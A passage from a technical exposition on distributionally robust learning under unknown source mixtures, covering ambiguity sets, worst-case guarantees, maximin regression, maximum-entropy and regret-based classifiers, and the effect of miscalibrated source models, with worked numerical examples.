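To maximise $\beta\cdot L$ over it, attach a multiplier $\tau>0$ to the divergence and $\nu$ to the requirement that the weights sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta_k$ to zero gives $L_k-\tau\big(\log(\beta_k/\bar\beta_k)+1\big)-\nu=0$, and hence

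$$\beta_k=\frac{\bar\beta_k\exp(L_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\bar\beta_j\exp(L_j/\tau)}.$$

A binary search finds the $\tau$ for which the divergence equals $\rho$. The weights stay near $\bar\beta$ when $\tau$ is large and concentrate on the worst source as $\tau$ approaches zero. Every source with a positive reference weight keeps a positive weight for any $\tau > 0$, whereas the Euclidean ball can set such a weight to zero. With uniform reference weights, the KL ball contains the whole simplex when $\rho \geq \log K$.

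For small radii, the choice of ambiguity set has little effect on the worst-case loss. In the three-source example, $\rho=0.06$ corresponds to $\tau\approx0.69$ and gives a worst-case loss of 0.584, compared with 0.585 for the Euclidean ball of radius 0.2.

### Caps and general convex sets

Another approach is to limit each weight separately. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, train language models for an unknown mix of topics, with the topics in the role of sources. In the notation used here, their set requires

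$$\beta_k\le\frac{\bar\beta_k}{\alpha}\quad\text{for every }k,\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

Equivalently, $\bar\beta=\alpha\beta+(1-\alpha)\beta'$ for some other mixing vector $\beta'$, so the target mix $\beta$ makes up a share $\alpha$ of the reference mix $\bar\beta$. The worst loss over this set is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the reference mix.

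Finding the worst weights requires only sorting the sources by loss. The source with the largest loss gets as much weight as its cap allows, then the source with the next largest, and so on until the weights sum to one. With uniform reference weights and $\alpha=2/3$, every cap is 0.5. In the example, the third and second sources therefore get half the weight each, and the worst loss is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.5=0.65$. If the reference weights are uniform and $\alpha=j/K$ for a whole number $j$, the worst loss is the unweighted average of the $j$ largest losses.

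Caps are useful when some source may be defective. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) points out that a few outlier groups can dominate the full-simplex objective. Suppose one of ten hospitals recorded its outcomes almost at random. No classifier does well there, so that hospital alone may determine the worst case. With $\alpha=0.3$, it can have at most a third of the weight, and the rest must go to hospitals the classifier can learn from.

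We can also add lower limits on the weights. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes earlier work that restricted unknown mixture probabilities to a box, with limits on each probability, or to an ellipsoid. For a box, we find the worst case by giving every source its minimum weight and then distributing the rest in order of loss, highest first.

Mohri and colleagues allow any set $\Lambda$ of mixing vectors. Because the loss is linear in the mixing vector, replacing $\Lambda$ by its *convex hull*, which adds all weighted averages of its members, does not change the worst loss. This makes it easy to use a list of scenarios. Suppose the plausible mixes are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). With the source losses above, their losses are 0.38, 0.50 and 0.53, so the worst loss is 0.53 whether the set contains only these three mixes or all their weighted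 averages too. If linear inequalities describe the set, such as "source 1 has at least as much weight as source 2", finding the worst $\beta$ is a linear programme, and some vertex attains the maximum.

| Set of mixing vectors, with uniform $\bar\beta$ | Worst weights for losses (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar\beta$ only | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 |
| KL ball, $\rho=0.06$ | 0.203, 0.313, 0.484 | 0.584 |
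| Euclidean ball, $\varepsilon_2=0.2$ | 0.192, 0.333, 0.475 | 0.585 |
| Each weight between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.590 |
| Each weight at most 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.650 |
| Full simplex | 0, 0, 1 | 0.800 |

The Euclidean ball and the caps of 0.5 put almost the same limit on the weight of any single source, but only the caps let the second player drop the easiest source entirely.

### What the worst case guarantees

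Suppose that the target conditional is $\sum_k\beta^*_k\,p_k(y\mid x)$ for some $\beta^*$ in $B$, and that we know the target's input distribution and the source conditionals. Then for every classifier $f$,

$$R_{\text{target}}(f)=\beta^*\cdot L\ \le\ \max_{\beta\in B}\beta\cdot L.$$

The guarantee holds because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. It covers any classifier, whether or not we trained it robustly. Robust training chooses the classifier with the smallest upper bound. In practice we estimate the inputs and the conditionals from samples, so the guarantee holds only up to the estimation error.

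Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, build part of that error into the set. They work with joint distributions and let the mixing vector range over the full simplex. Around each client's sample they place a *Wasserstein ball*, which contains the distributions reachable by moving the data a limited distance. If every ball contains its client's true distribution, the set contains every mixture of the true distributions, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss with high probability. They also show that, under the same condition, the bound exceeds the true loss by at most a constant times $2r+D$, where $r$ is the largest radius and $D$ limits the distance between any two clients. More data allow a smaller $r$ but don't reduce $D$.

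For the Euclidean ball, the overestimate is at most $2\varepsilon_2\|c\|_2$, because $\beta^*\cdot L$ is at least $\bar\beta\cdot L-\varepsilon_2\|c\|_2$. In the example, the true loss can range from 0.415 to 0.585.

Now suppose that $\beta^*$ is outside the ball. The point on the line from $\bar\beta$ to $\beta^*$ at distance $\varepsilon_2$ from $\bar\beta$ belongs to $B$, and the rest of the way has length $\|\beta^*-\bar\beta\|_2-\varepsilon_2$. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to that remainder gives

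$$R_{\text{target}}(f)\ \le\ \max_{\beta\in B}\beta\cdot L+\big(\|\beta^*-\bar\beta\|_2-\varepsilon_2\big)\|c\|_2.$$

If the true weights are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), their distance from uniform is 0.356, which exceeds the radius of the ambiguity set by 0.156. The bound is then $0.585+0.156\times0.424=0.651$, and the actual loss is 0.65. When the true weights lie just outside the set, the loss can exceed the worst case over the set by only a small amount, which is smaller still if the classifier's losses on the sources are similar.

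If the target conditional is not a mixture of the sources, Mohri and colleagues add a term to the bound. The term is the largest possible loss $M$ times the distance from the target to the nearest mixture in the set, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Cross-entropy has no largest value unless we keep the predicted probabilities above some minimum. If the minimum is 0.01, $M$ is about 4.6, so even a modest distance can make the bound useless.

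### Coverage against caution

A larger set is more likely to contain the target, but it makes the classifier prepare for mixtures that may never occur. An example by Mohri and colleagues shows the cost. All cases have the same input, so a classifier only has to choose one number, the probability of label 0. In source 1 the label is always 1, and in source 2 both labels are equally likely. The table gives the best choice for three sets of weights, and its cross-entropy loss on three possible targets. (Mohri and colleagues compare the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the same calculation.)

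| Weights on source 2 that the set allows | Probability of label 0 | Loss if the target is source 1 | Loss on an equal mixture | Loss if the target is source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.562 | 0.837 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.568 | 0.780 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If the equal mixture was right, using the narrow interval barely increases the loss. On source 2, it reduces the loss by about two fifths as much as the full simplex would. The full simplex gives the same loss for every mixture, but on source 1 that loss is more than twice the first classifier's.

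On real data, the amount by which robust training raises the error at unchanged proportions varies by dataset. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* compares average-loss training with training over a KL ball of radius 0.5, using linear models and mixtures of groups. On a letter-recognition dataset, robust training lowered the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% but raised the error at unchanged proportions from 17.5% to 34.2%, a trade-off that is worthwhile only if the proportions change a lot. On a dataset of phishing websites, it lowered the worst-case error from 7.6% to 6.5% without raising the error at unchanged proportions.

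Oren and colleagues measured the effect of choosing the wrong set size. They trained language models on restaurant reviews mixed with news and tested them on reviews alone, so the correct $\alpha$ was the reviews' share of the training text. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word, and used a training loss that compared each topic with a simple baseline model. A wrong $\alpha$ raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. When the training text was all reviews, so that robustness was unnecessary, the most cautious setting, $\alpha=0.2$, raised it by about 2 points. When reviews were only a tenth of the text, every $\alpha$ they tried gave lower perplexity than ordinary training.

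They never went below $\alpha=0.2$ in their main comparison because smaller values made training unstable. At $\alpha=0.2$, a topic's share can grow at most five-fold, so reviews that make up a tenth of the training text can reach only half. A test on reviews alone is therefore outside the set, and the guarantee does not apply. The robust model's perplexity was still 5.5 points lower than that of ordinary training, which fits the bound above, since a set that reaches only part of the way towards the target can still help.

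### Why unlabelled data cannot set the radius

In the constant-weight model, unlabelled inputs carry no information about $\beta^*$ because they do not reveal the target's conditional distribution. A rule that sets the radius from these inputs therefore gives the same value whether $\beta^*$ equals $\bar\beta$ or lies at a corner of the simplex. A radius too small to reach the corner excludes the target from the ambiguity set in the second case, while a larger one makes the classifier needlessly conservative in the first. More unlabelled inputs would not help, because $\varepsilon_2$ is not a margin for sampling error that shrinks as data accumulate.

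We can estimate every $L_k$ from unlabelled inputs and the source conditionals, and then see how the average loss $\bar\beta\cdot L$ rises and the spread $\|c\|_2$ falls as we train with larger radii. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* recommends choosing the radius by weighing two such quantities, estimated by cross-validation. These estimates show how much protection we gain for a given rise in average loss, but not whether the target is inside the set.

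Wang and colleagues recommend using domain expertise to choose the set, or using the full simplex when little is known. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest a large or even infinite radius when there is no prior knowledge, because they found that mixing the conditionals does not make training unstable. But stable training does not show that the level of caution is well chosen, and in their main experiments they selected both radii with ten labelled target cases per class. Labels provide the information about $\beta^*$ that inputs lack, and they can also be used to learn a better centre for the set.

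Kim and colleagues also tried a selection method that needs no target labels. It holds out each source in turn, trains the classifier on the others, and tests it on the held-out source. The results measure how much the sources differ from each other, which can guide the choice of $\varepsilon_2$ if the target differs from the sources in a similar way, as a sixth hospital might differ from the other five. But random subsamples of a single dataset differ only by chance, so holding one out reveals little about how far the target's proportions may have moved.

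## What the robust classifier predicts, and how the loss decides it

For a given set $B$ of mixing vectors, the loss determines which mixture is the worst, and so what the robust model predicts. Regression, where the label is a number, is the simplest case because the robust model has an explicit formula.

### Regression: the mixture nearest to zero

Let $f_k(x)$ be the mean label at input $x$ in source $k$, with labels measured as deviations from some baseline, such as an overall average. In DRoL, Wang and colleagues score a model $f$ by its *explained variance*, the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error compared with always predicting zero:

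$$V_\beta(f)=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[Y^2-(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

Here the inputs come from the target and the labels from the mixture with weights $\beta$. The robust model maximises the smallest value of $V_\beta(f)$ over $B$.

Write $f_\beta=\sum_k\beta_k f_k$ for the mixture's mean label and $\|f\|^2$ for the average of $f(X)^2$ over the target inputs. Expanding the squares gives

$$V_\beta(f)=\|f_\beta\|^2-\|f_\beta-f\|^2.$$

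The label noise cancels because it adds the same amount to both squared errors. Only the means $f_k$ remain, so the result below needs only that the target's mean label is a mixture of the sources' means, not that its whole conditional distribution is a mixture of theirs.

If we knew $\beta$, the best model would be $f_\beta$, which explains a variance of $\|f_\beta\|^2$. A second player who had to move first would therefore pick the mixture with the smallest $\|f_\beta\|^2$. Wang and colleagues prove that the order of play makes no difference, provided that $B$ is convex and the class of models is convex and contains every $f_k$. The robust model is

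$$f^*=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta^*_k f_k,\qquad \beta^*=\arg\min_{\beta\in B}\ \beta^{\top}\Gamma\beta,\qquad \Gamma_{jk}=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\big[f_j(X)f_k(X)\big].$$

We can estimate $\Gamma$ from the source models and the unlabelled target inputs.

$f^*$ is the mixture nearest to the origin, which is the model that always predicts zero. Moving from $f^*$ towards another $f_\beta$ in the set cannot reduce the distance to the origin, so the average of $f_\beta(X)f^*(X)$ is at least $\|f^*\|^2$. Therefore $V_\beta(f^*)\ge\|f^*\|^2$ for every $\beta$ in $B$. No model can guarantee more, because no model explains more than $\|f^*\|^2$ under the weights $\beta^*$.

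Suppose that two input variables are uncorrelated in the target, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the source models are $f_1=2x_1+x_2$ and $f_2=2x_1-3x_2$. Then

$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&13\end{pmatrix},$$

the best weights over the simplex are 0.75 and 0.25, and $f^*=2x_1$. The shared effect of $x_1$ stays and the conflicting effects of $x_2$ cancel. This model explains a variance of 4 in both sources. The plain average of the source models, $2x_1-x_2$, explains 9 in source 2 but only 1 in source 1.

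Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the coefficients of the robust linear model *maximin effects*. *Magging* (2014) describes how to estimate them from large datasets by fitting a model to each group separately and taking a weighted average of the fits. As *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* points out, a variable whose coefficient has the same sign in every source always has a non-zero coefficient in the robust model, because a weighted average of numbers with the same sign keeps that sign. A coefficient can also be non-zero when the signs differ, although the same paper interprets a non-zero coefficient as evidence that the effect has the same direction everywhere. For example, if the source models are $2x_1+x_2$ and $4x_1-x_2$, the mixture nearest to the origin is the first model, so $x_2$ keeps its coefficient of 1. Cancelling it would require some weight on the second model, whose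 larger $x_1$ coefficient would move the mixture further from the origin.

Wang and colleagues simulated five sources with 200 input variables. Ten variables had a coefficient of 0.5 in every source, and three others had random coefficients that differed between sources. As the samples grew from 100 to 1,200 per source, the robust model's coefficients approached the shared part alone, while the coefficients of a model fitted to the pooled data stayed at a squared distance of about 0.4 from the shared part. The robust model also explained more variance in targets with new random coefficients for the three variables. The random coefficients can cancel completely only if some weighted average of them across the sources is zero for all three variables at once. With five sources and three such variables, the chance of this is 5 in 16, so the simulation used a favourable draw.

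### Squared error and regret

With ordinary squared error, the loss in source $k$ is $\|f_k-f\|^2+\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of its label noise. No model can reduce $\sigma_k^2$, but the second player can put more weight on the sources where it is large.

Take two sources and the full simplex, let $\beta$ be the weight on source 1, and let $D=\|f_1-f_2\|^2$. The best model for a known $\beta$ is again $f_\beta$, and its expected loss is

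$$\beta(1-\beta)D+\beta\sigma_1^2+(1-\beta)\sigma_2^2.$$

The second player maximises this. The derivative is $(1-2\beta)D+\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\beta^*=\frac12+\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2D},$$

or 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, if this falls outside the allowed range. (One version of the paper by Wang and colleagues prints this formula without the 2 in the denominator, although the preceding line of their proof leads to the formula given here.) If the noise variances differ by $D$ or more, the robust model is simply the model of the noisier source. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with two sources, squared error likewise favoured the noisier one, while explained variance reduced the effect.

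*Regret*, a model's loss minus the loss of the best model for the same mixture, also removes the noise. For squared error, it equals $\|f_\beta-f\|^2$. The second player picks the mixture whose $f_\beta$ is farthest from $f$, so the robust model is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every $f_\beta$ in the set. With two sources and the full simplex, the robust model is the midpoint between $f_1$ and $f_2$.

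The table compares the three criteria over the full simplex for $f_1=x$ and $f_2=3x$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Criterion | Robust model if both noise variances are 1 | Robust model if they are 1 in source 1 and 5 in source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | $x$ | $x$ |
| Squared error | $2x$ | $3x$ |
| Regret | $2x$ | $2x$ |

Wang and colleagues prefer explained variance to regret because it is easier to combine with a restricted set. Regret requires finding the centre of the smallest ball around the set, which is feasible for the full simplex but NP-hard for general convex sets, such as intersections of several ellipsoids. They also show that if $B$ contains the mixtures whose predictions lie within a small distance of the reference mixture's, regret yields the reference mixture whatever that distance is. Regret also yields the reference mixture when $B$ is a Euclidean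 ball around $\bar\beta$ that does not reach the edge of the simplex, because the centre of a symmetric set is also the centre of the smallest ball around it, so the radius $\varepsilon_2$ has no effect on the model.

Explained variance has its own bias, towards weak effects. If the inputs do not predict the labels at all in one source, that source's $f_k$ is zero, and the solution over the full simplex is $f^*=0$, however well the inputs predict the labels in the other sources.

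### Classification: the mixture with the highest entropy

If we applied DRoL to two labels coded as 0 and 1, its prediction would depend on which label is coded as 1. Suppose patients with some test result die 10% of the time at one hospital and 40% of the time at another. DRoL chooses the mixture nearest to zero. If death is 1, that mixture has a death rate of 10%. If survival is 1, it has a survival rate of 60%, so its death rate is 40%.

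Cross-entropy loss treats the labels symmetrically. Let $g(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to label $y$, and suppose for now that $g$ can be any function of the input. Write $p_\beta=\sum_k\beta_k p_k$. The classifier's loss on this mixture splits into two parts:

$$R_\beta(g)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\Big[-\sum_y p_\beta(y\mid X)\log p_\beta(y\mid X)\Big]}_{\mathcal{H}(\beta)}+\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\beta(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,g(\cdot\mid X)\big)\big].$$

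The first part, $\mathcal{H}(\beta)$, is the average *conditional entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the label is when we know the input. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture to the classifier's prediction, which is zero only when $g=p_\beta$. For a known $\beta$, the best classifier therefore predicts $p_\beta$ and has a loss of $\mathcal{H}(\beta)$. A second player who moved first would choose the mixture with the highest entropy. As in regression, the order of play makes no difference, so the robust classifier is

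$$g^*(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k^*\,p_k(y\mid x),\qquad \beta^*=\arg\max_{\beta\in B}\ \mathcal{H}(\beta).$$

We can verify this by moving a small step from $\beta^*$ towards another $\beta$ in $B$. The entropy changes at the rate $R_\beta(g^*)-\mathcal{H}(\beta^*)$, which cannot be positive because $\beta^*$ has the highest entropy in $B$. The loss of $g^*$ is therefore at most $\mathcal{H}(\beta^*)$ on every mixture in the set. Any other classifier has a loss greater than $\mathcal{H}(\beta^*)$ on $\beta^*$.

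The result is a case of a general duality. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that the distribution with the highest entropy in a convex set is also the prediction with the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy. The paper traces this to work by Topsøe in 1979 and extends it to other losses, each with its own kind of entropy. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) proves the version for predicting a label from an input, with conditional entropy in place of entropy. The classifiers in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) rest on the same principle, but use sets of distributions defined by constraints on expected values.

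With a single input and two labels, the robust classifier predicts the probability closest to 0.5 that a mixture of the sources can produce, because entropy is highest there. If source 1 gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 and source 2 gives it 0.2, the mixtures cover every probability from 0.2 to 0.9, so the classifier predicts 0.5, with a weight of 3/7 on source 1 and 4/7 on source 2. If the sources give 0.9 and 0.6, it predicts 0.6, the same as source 2. For the two hospitals with death rates of 10% and 40%, it predicts 40%. When an outcome is rare in every source, the classifier therefore tends to predict the highest rate found in any of them.

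The same $\beta$ applies to every input, so the prediction at one input depends on which other inputs occur in the target. Suppose the target has two equally common inputs. Sources 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 at the first input, and 0.9 and 0.6 at the second. The average entropy is highest when source 1 has a weight of about 0.31, so the predictions are 0.41 and 0.69. Considered separately, the inputs would get predictions of 0.5 and 0.6. If the second input became rarer, source 1's weight would rise towards 3/7.

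For $C$ labels, the entropy of a distribution is $\log C$ minus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. The robust classifier therefore predicts the mixture nearest to uniform guessing, much as DRoL predicts the mixture nearest to zero in regression. DRoL protects against sources with noisy labels by subtracting the loss of always predicting zero, which is larger in those sources, from each source's loss. Subtracting the loss of uniform guessing has no such effect in classification, because that loss is $\log C$ in every source.

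Grünwald and Dawid show that if we subtract the loss of another reference prediction, the solution is the distribution nearest to that reference. In the example of the two hospitals, a mixture of 10% and 40% can equal any reference death rate between them, so the prediction would be the same as the reference. A reference of 15%, for instance, would give a prediction of 15%.

For the error rate, the matching entropy is one minus the probability of the most likely label. With source probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for label 1, the worst mixture again gives it probability 0.5, so both labels are equally good predictions for that mixture. But neither is robust, because always predicting 1 is wrong 80% of the time in source 2, and always predicting 0 is wrong 90% of the time in source 1. The robust rule chooses a label at random with equal probability and is wrong half the time in both sources. Farnia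 and Tse's theorem for such losses therefore allows random predictions, and guarantees only that some best response to the worst distribution is robust.

### Regret: the mixture that reaches capacity

Under cross-entropy, the regret is the divergence term alone. This term is convex in $\beta$, so over the full simplex it is largest at a corner, and the robust classifier minimises the largest divergence from any single source. The solution is again a mixture of the source conditionals, but its weights maximise

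$$I(\beta)=\mathcal{H}(\beta)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\mathcal{H}_k,$$

where $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the average conditional entropy of source $k$. The subtracted term is the only change from the previous objective, and it means that a source no longer gains weight merely because its labels are unpredictable.

$I(\beta)$ is the *mutual information* between the source and the label, given the input. It measures how much our uncertainty about a label falls, on average, when we learn which source it came from. Information theorists call its largest value the *capacity* of a channel that turns $k$ into a label. This capacity equals the smallest achievable worst-case regret, a result known as the *redundancy-capacity theorem*, which Grünwald and Dawid derive as a special case of their results.

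At the optimum, every source with positive weight has the same regret, a property that *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves for a wider family of divergences. For one input, two labels and two sources, this is enough to find the prediction. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the sources' probabilities for label 1, $g$ the classifier's, and $H(p)$ the entropy of a two-label distribution with probability $p$. Equating the two divergences gives

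$$\log\frac{g}{1-g}=\frac{H(p_2)-H(p_1)}{p_1-p_2}.$$

For 0.9 and 0.2, the right-hand side is $(0.500-0.325)/0.7=0.250$, so $g\approx0.56$. For 0.9 and 0.6, it is $(0.673-0.325)/0.3=1.160$, so $g\approx0.76$.

| Source probabilities | Criterion | Prediction | Loss in source 1 | Loss in source 2 | Regret in source 1 | Regret in source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | Loss | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
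| 0.9 and 0.2 | Regret | 0.56 | 0.601 | 0.776 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | Loss | 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | Regret | 0.76 | 0.389 | 0.737 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025), in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*, study a predictor that has seen data from the unknown source. Their optimal predictor is also a mixture, but it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, because the earlier data are evidence about the source. Bayes' rule also gives the input-dependent weights $w_k(x)$ of a joint mixture, with the input as the evidence.

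### When the vaguest source dominates

If both labels are equally likely at every input in one source, no mixture has higher entropy than that source. Over the full simplex, the robust classifier therefore predicts 0.5 everywhere, as in the earlier example by Mohri and colleagues, no matter how predictable the labels are in the other sources. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but a classifier that ignores its input would also satisfy it.

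Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, make the general objection that minimising the worst-case loss does not keep the regret small on every distribution. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, minimising the worst-case loss leaves a regret of 0.226 on source 1, although a regret of 0.064 on both sources was possible. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst-case regret instead, and prove that under suitable conditions this makes the regret low on all the test distributions considered.

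Regret isn't always the better criterion. In the same example, using it lowers the loss in source 1 from 0.551 to 0.389 but raises the loss in source 2 from 0.673 to 0.737. If source 2 is a hospital whose patients already get the least reliable predictions, making those predictions worse may be unacceptable. The choice depends on whether we want to limit the total loss or only the part that a better classifier could have avoided.

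Worst-case regret also leaves a defective source with a lot of influence. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, suppose the one with unreliable records gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 and the other nine give it 0.9. Worst-case loss over the full simplex leads to a prediction of 0.5. Worst-case regret leads to 0.72, which still puts a weight of 46% on the defective hospital, because nine hospitals that agree count for no more than one. Capping every weight at one third works better here, giving a prediction of 0.77 even with the ordinary loss.

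With regret and a small set, the size of the set barely affects the prediction, as in regression. For the earlier sources with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, if each weight can range from 0.4 to 0.6, the mixtures cover probabilities from 0.72 to 0.78. Minimizing worst-case loss gives a prediction of 0.72, while minimizing worst-case regret gives 0.750, the centre of the interval. If the weights can range from 0.3 to 0.7, the loss-based prediction falls to 0.69, while the regret-based prediction rises only to 0.752.

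### Classifiers that cannot represent the mixture

A linear classifier such as logistic regression usually cannot equal the worst-case mixture, even when every source follows a logistic model, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not logistic. Linear regression avoids this problem because the average of linear functions is linear, so maximin effects have an explicit formula. Guo and colleagues have no such formula for the linear classifier in CG-DRO.

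For a linear classifier, the minimization and maximization can still be swapped because cross-entropy is convex in the coefficients. The robust solution is the best linear classifier for the mixture on which linear classifiers do worst. A source can now dominate that mixture because linear classifiers fit it badly, even if its labels contain no noise.

For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common in the target. In source 1 the label is 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and in source 2 the label equals $x_1$, so the sources agree when $x_2=0$ and disagree when $x_2=1$. An unrestricted robust classifier predicts the agreed label with certainty when $x_2=0$ and gives each label probability 0.5 when $x_2=1$, for an average loss of 0.347. But no linear classifier does better on source 1 than predicting 0.5 everywhere, which has a loss of 0.693.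 Over the full simplex, the robust linear classifier therefore predicts 0.5 everywhere, even where the sources agree.

Farnia and Tse's work helps to explain this. They consider all conditional distributions that give the same average products of the inputs with an indicator for each label. Logistic regression is the robust solution over that set, even when any classifier is allowed. If the inputs include a constant, a linear classifier's cross-entropy loss depends on the labels only through these averages. Using only linear classifiers is therefore equivalent to enlarging the ambiguity set to include every conditional distribution with the same averages as some mixture in $B$. Source 1 has the same averages as random labels, so the enlarged set contains random labels.

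Regret helps here if we measure it against the best linear classifier for each source. On source 1 even that classifier has a loss of 0.693, so regret counts only the loss above 0.693. The robust linear classifier then gives a probability of 0.8 to the label that equals $x_1$, and its regret is 0.223 on both sources.

A large neural network can come close to the unrestricted solution, but we could also compute that solution without training a new classifier. $\mathcal{H}(\beta)$ is a concave function of only $K$ weights, and we can estimate it from the source models and the unlabelled target inputs. We could then find $\beta^*$ and predict with the weighted average of the source models, as DRoL does in regression, though each prediction would require running up to $K$ models. Both approaches use the entropy of the estimated conditionals. If a source has so few examples that its fitted model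 stays close to 0.5, it therefore gains weight just as a source with unpredictable labels would.

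## Where the source conditionals come from

So far we have treated each $p_k(y\mid x)$ as known. In practice we fit a model $\hat p_k(y\mid x)$ to labelled examples from source $k$. The ambiguity set then consists of mixtures of the fitted models. The targets it contains depend on how well the models fit and on what we chose to count as a source.

### One network, many small regressions

If every source has plenty of data, we can train a separate model on each, as DRoL does. This is wasteful when the sources are small or nearly alike, so Kim and colleagues share most of the model between them. They train one network on all the source data and remove its last layer. What remains is a *feature map* $z(x)$, which turns an image into a list of numbers. On these features they fit a logistic regression for each source:

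$$\hat p_k(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(w_{k,y}\cdot z(x)+b_{k,y}\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(w_{k,y'}\cdot z(x)+b_{k,y'}\big)}.$$

The right-hand side is the *softmax* function, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Only the coefficients $w$ and $b$ differ between sources, so adding a source requires fitting one small regression instead of training another network.

Sharing the features limits how the sources can differ. Two sources' regressions can give the same feature opposite signs, but neither can use a feature that the network didn't extract. Suppose a laboratory value predicts death only among nursing-home patients, who make up 5% of the pooled records. A network trained for average loss may not capture that value in its features, and then no regression on those features, or mixture of such regressions, can recover it.

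Kim and colleagues also build the conditionals with two existing adaptation methods, which use the unlabelled target inputs as well. CDAN, from *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017), trains a discriminator to tell source from target examples by their features and predicted class probabilities together, and trains the feature map to make the two domains indistinguishable to it. STAR, from *Stochastic Classifiers for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), draws many classifiers from a normal distribution over classifier weights and uses their disagreements to find regions where the source and target features are not aligned.

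A model built this way is a classifier trained on source $k$'s labels and adapted to the target, so it no longer estimates source $k$'s conditional distribution. Kim and colleagues argue that mixtures of such classifiers are closer to the target, and they did help on digit images. But the set of mixtures now also depends on the adaptation method's assumptions. Kim and colleagues point out that CDAN and similar methods can align backgrounds instead of birds when the two are correlated in the source. On the benchmarks with such misleading cues, they report results for their method only with logistic regressions.

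### When the probabilities are wrong

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients given a 30% chance of death, 30% die. Kim and colleagues treat the softmax outputs as "practical probability estimates" and do not report a calibration check.

The regressions may be overconfident. They use features from a network already trained on the same labels, so the classes may be easier to separate on the training images than on new ones. ResNet-50, the network for bird photographs, also produces 2,048 features. If a source has fewer images than that, a linear rule can almost always separate its classes perfectly. The fitted probabilities then move towards 0 and 1 unless training stops early or penalises large coefficients.

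For example, patients with a severe test result die 10% of the time in one of the two hospitals and 40% in the other. Suppose both fitted models double the log-odds, so the estimated death rates become 1.2% and 30.8%. If the target resembles the second hospital, its true rate of 40% is outside the ambiguity set. Over the full simplex, the robust classifier predicts 30.8%, with an apparent worst-case loss of 0.617, but its actual loss on this target is 0.692.

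A target in the middle of the true set can also fall outside the estimated set. For the milder result, the true rates are 2% and 20%, but the estimates are 0.04% and 5.9%. An equal mixture of the hospitals has a true rate of 11%, which is higher than any mixture of the estimates.

We can bound the damage. Let $\delta_k$ be the average error of the fitted model over the target inputs,

$$\delta_k=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_y\big|\hat p_k(y\mid X)-p_k(y\mid X)\big|\Big],$$

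and let $\hat L_k$ be the classifier's risk when the labels come from $\hat p_k$. For a loss between 0 and $M$, replacing $p_k$ by $\hat p_k$ changes the risk by at most $M\delta_k$. If the target is a mixture of the true conditionals with weights $\beta^*$ in $B$, then

$$R_{\text{target}}(f)\ \le\ \max_{\beta\in B}\beta\cdot\hat L\;+\;M\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta^*_k\,\delta_k.$$

Enlarging $B$ does not remove the last term, because even the full simplex contains only mixtures of the fitted models. If those models all err in the same direction, every mixture of them does too.

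Recalibration helps with some errors. *Temperature scaling* divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. In the hospital example, dividing by 2 recovers the true rates exactly. But calibration is a weaker property than a small $\delta_k$. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average death rate is perfectly calibrated there but does not capture how the rate depends on the test results. Held-out source data also test the model on the source's inputs, whereas $\delta_k$ depends on the target's inputs. Guo and colleagues add a bias correction for this difference.

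### Recorded groups

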